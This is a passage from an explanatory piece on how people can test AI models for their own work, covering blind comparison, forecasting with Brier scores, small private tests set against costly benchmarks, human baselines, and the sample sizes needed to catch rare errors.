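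The evidence for blind comparison is less direct. In one experiment, people chose more sensibly when an AI looked like a black box than when it looked human, so presentation can distort judgement, but the experiment did not hide which model was which. The evidence for scoring predictions comes from outside AI. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that less than an hour of training in forecasting improved people's Brier scores by 6% to 11% in tournaments on world politics. Superforecasters' poor predictions of AI's performance on the mathematics olympiad suggest that forecasting skill in other fields may not fully carry over to AI.

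Testing the procedure directly would not be hard. Half of a group of new users could follow it while the rest spent the same number of hours using the model however they liked. Everyone would then predict how the model would do on new tasks from their own work, and researchers would compare the two groups' Brier scores.

Private tests cost little compared with large benchmarks. One run of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 at maximum effort cost about $26,000 with the standard harness, while the bookkeeper could check 20 files in a few hours. Benchmarks have the advantage of being standardised and easy to repeat, METR notes, though they often overestimate what models do in ordinary use. Other people can't check a private test unless they see the tasks, and sharing the tasks makes a leak more likely. Trials that measure time saved require people to do some work without AI, and METR expects the extra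 effort this takes to keep growing.

A low score can also mean that the tester wrote poor instructions. Trying a second prompt is reasonable, but someone who keeps rewriting the prompt until the model passes should test the final version on new tasks. A score is also hard to interpret without a measure of how well people do the same work. If the bookkeeper's assistant gets 14 of 20 files right, 15 is an acceptable score for a model.

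Comparisons with people also need a large enough sample of people. SimpleBench, a benchmark of everyday reasoning and trick questions, reports an average score of 83.7% for nine people. Its website used to say that people outperformed every model it had tested, the best of which scored 81.9%, but that claim is now crossed out. With so few people, a gap of less than two points was not strong evidence that people were better.

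Private tests are worst at finding rare errors. A bookkeeper would need to see the model handle 299 files in a row correctly to be fairly sure that it fails on no more than one in a hundred, and the model might be replaced before the test was over. If one wrong payment in a hundred would do real damage, checking every file the model handles is more practical.
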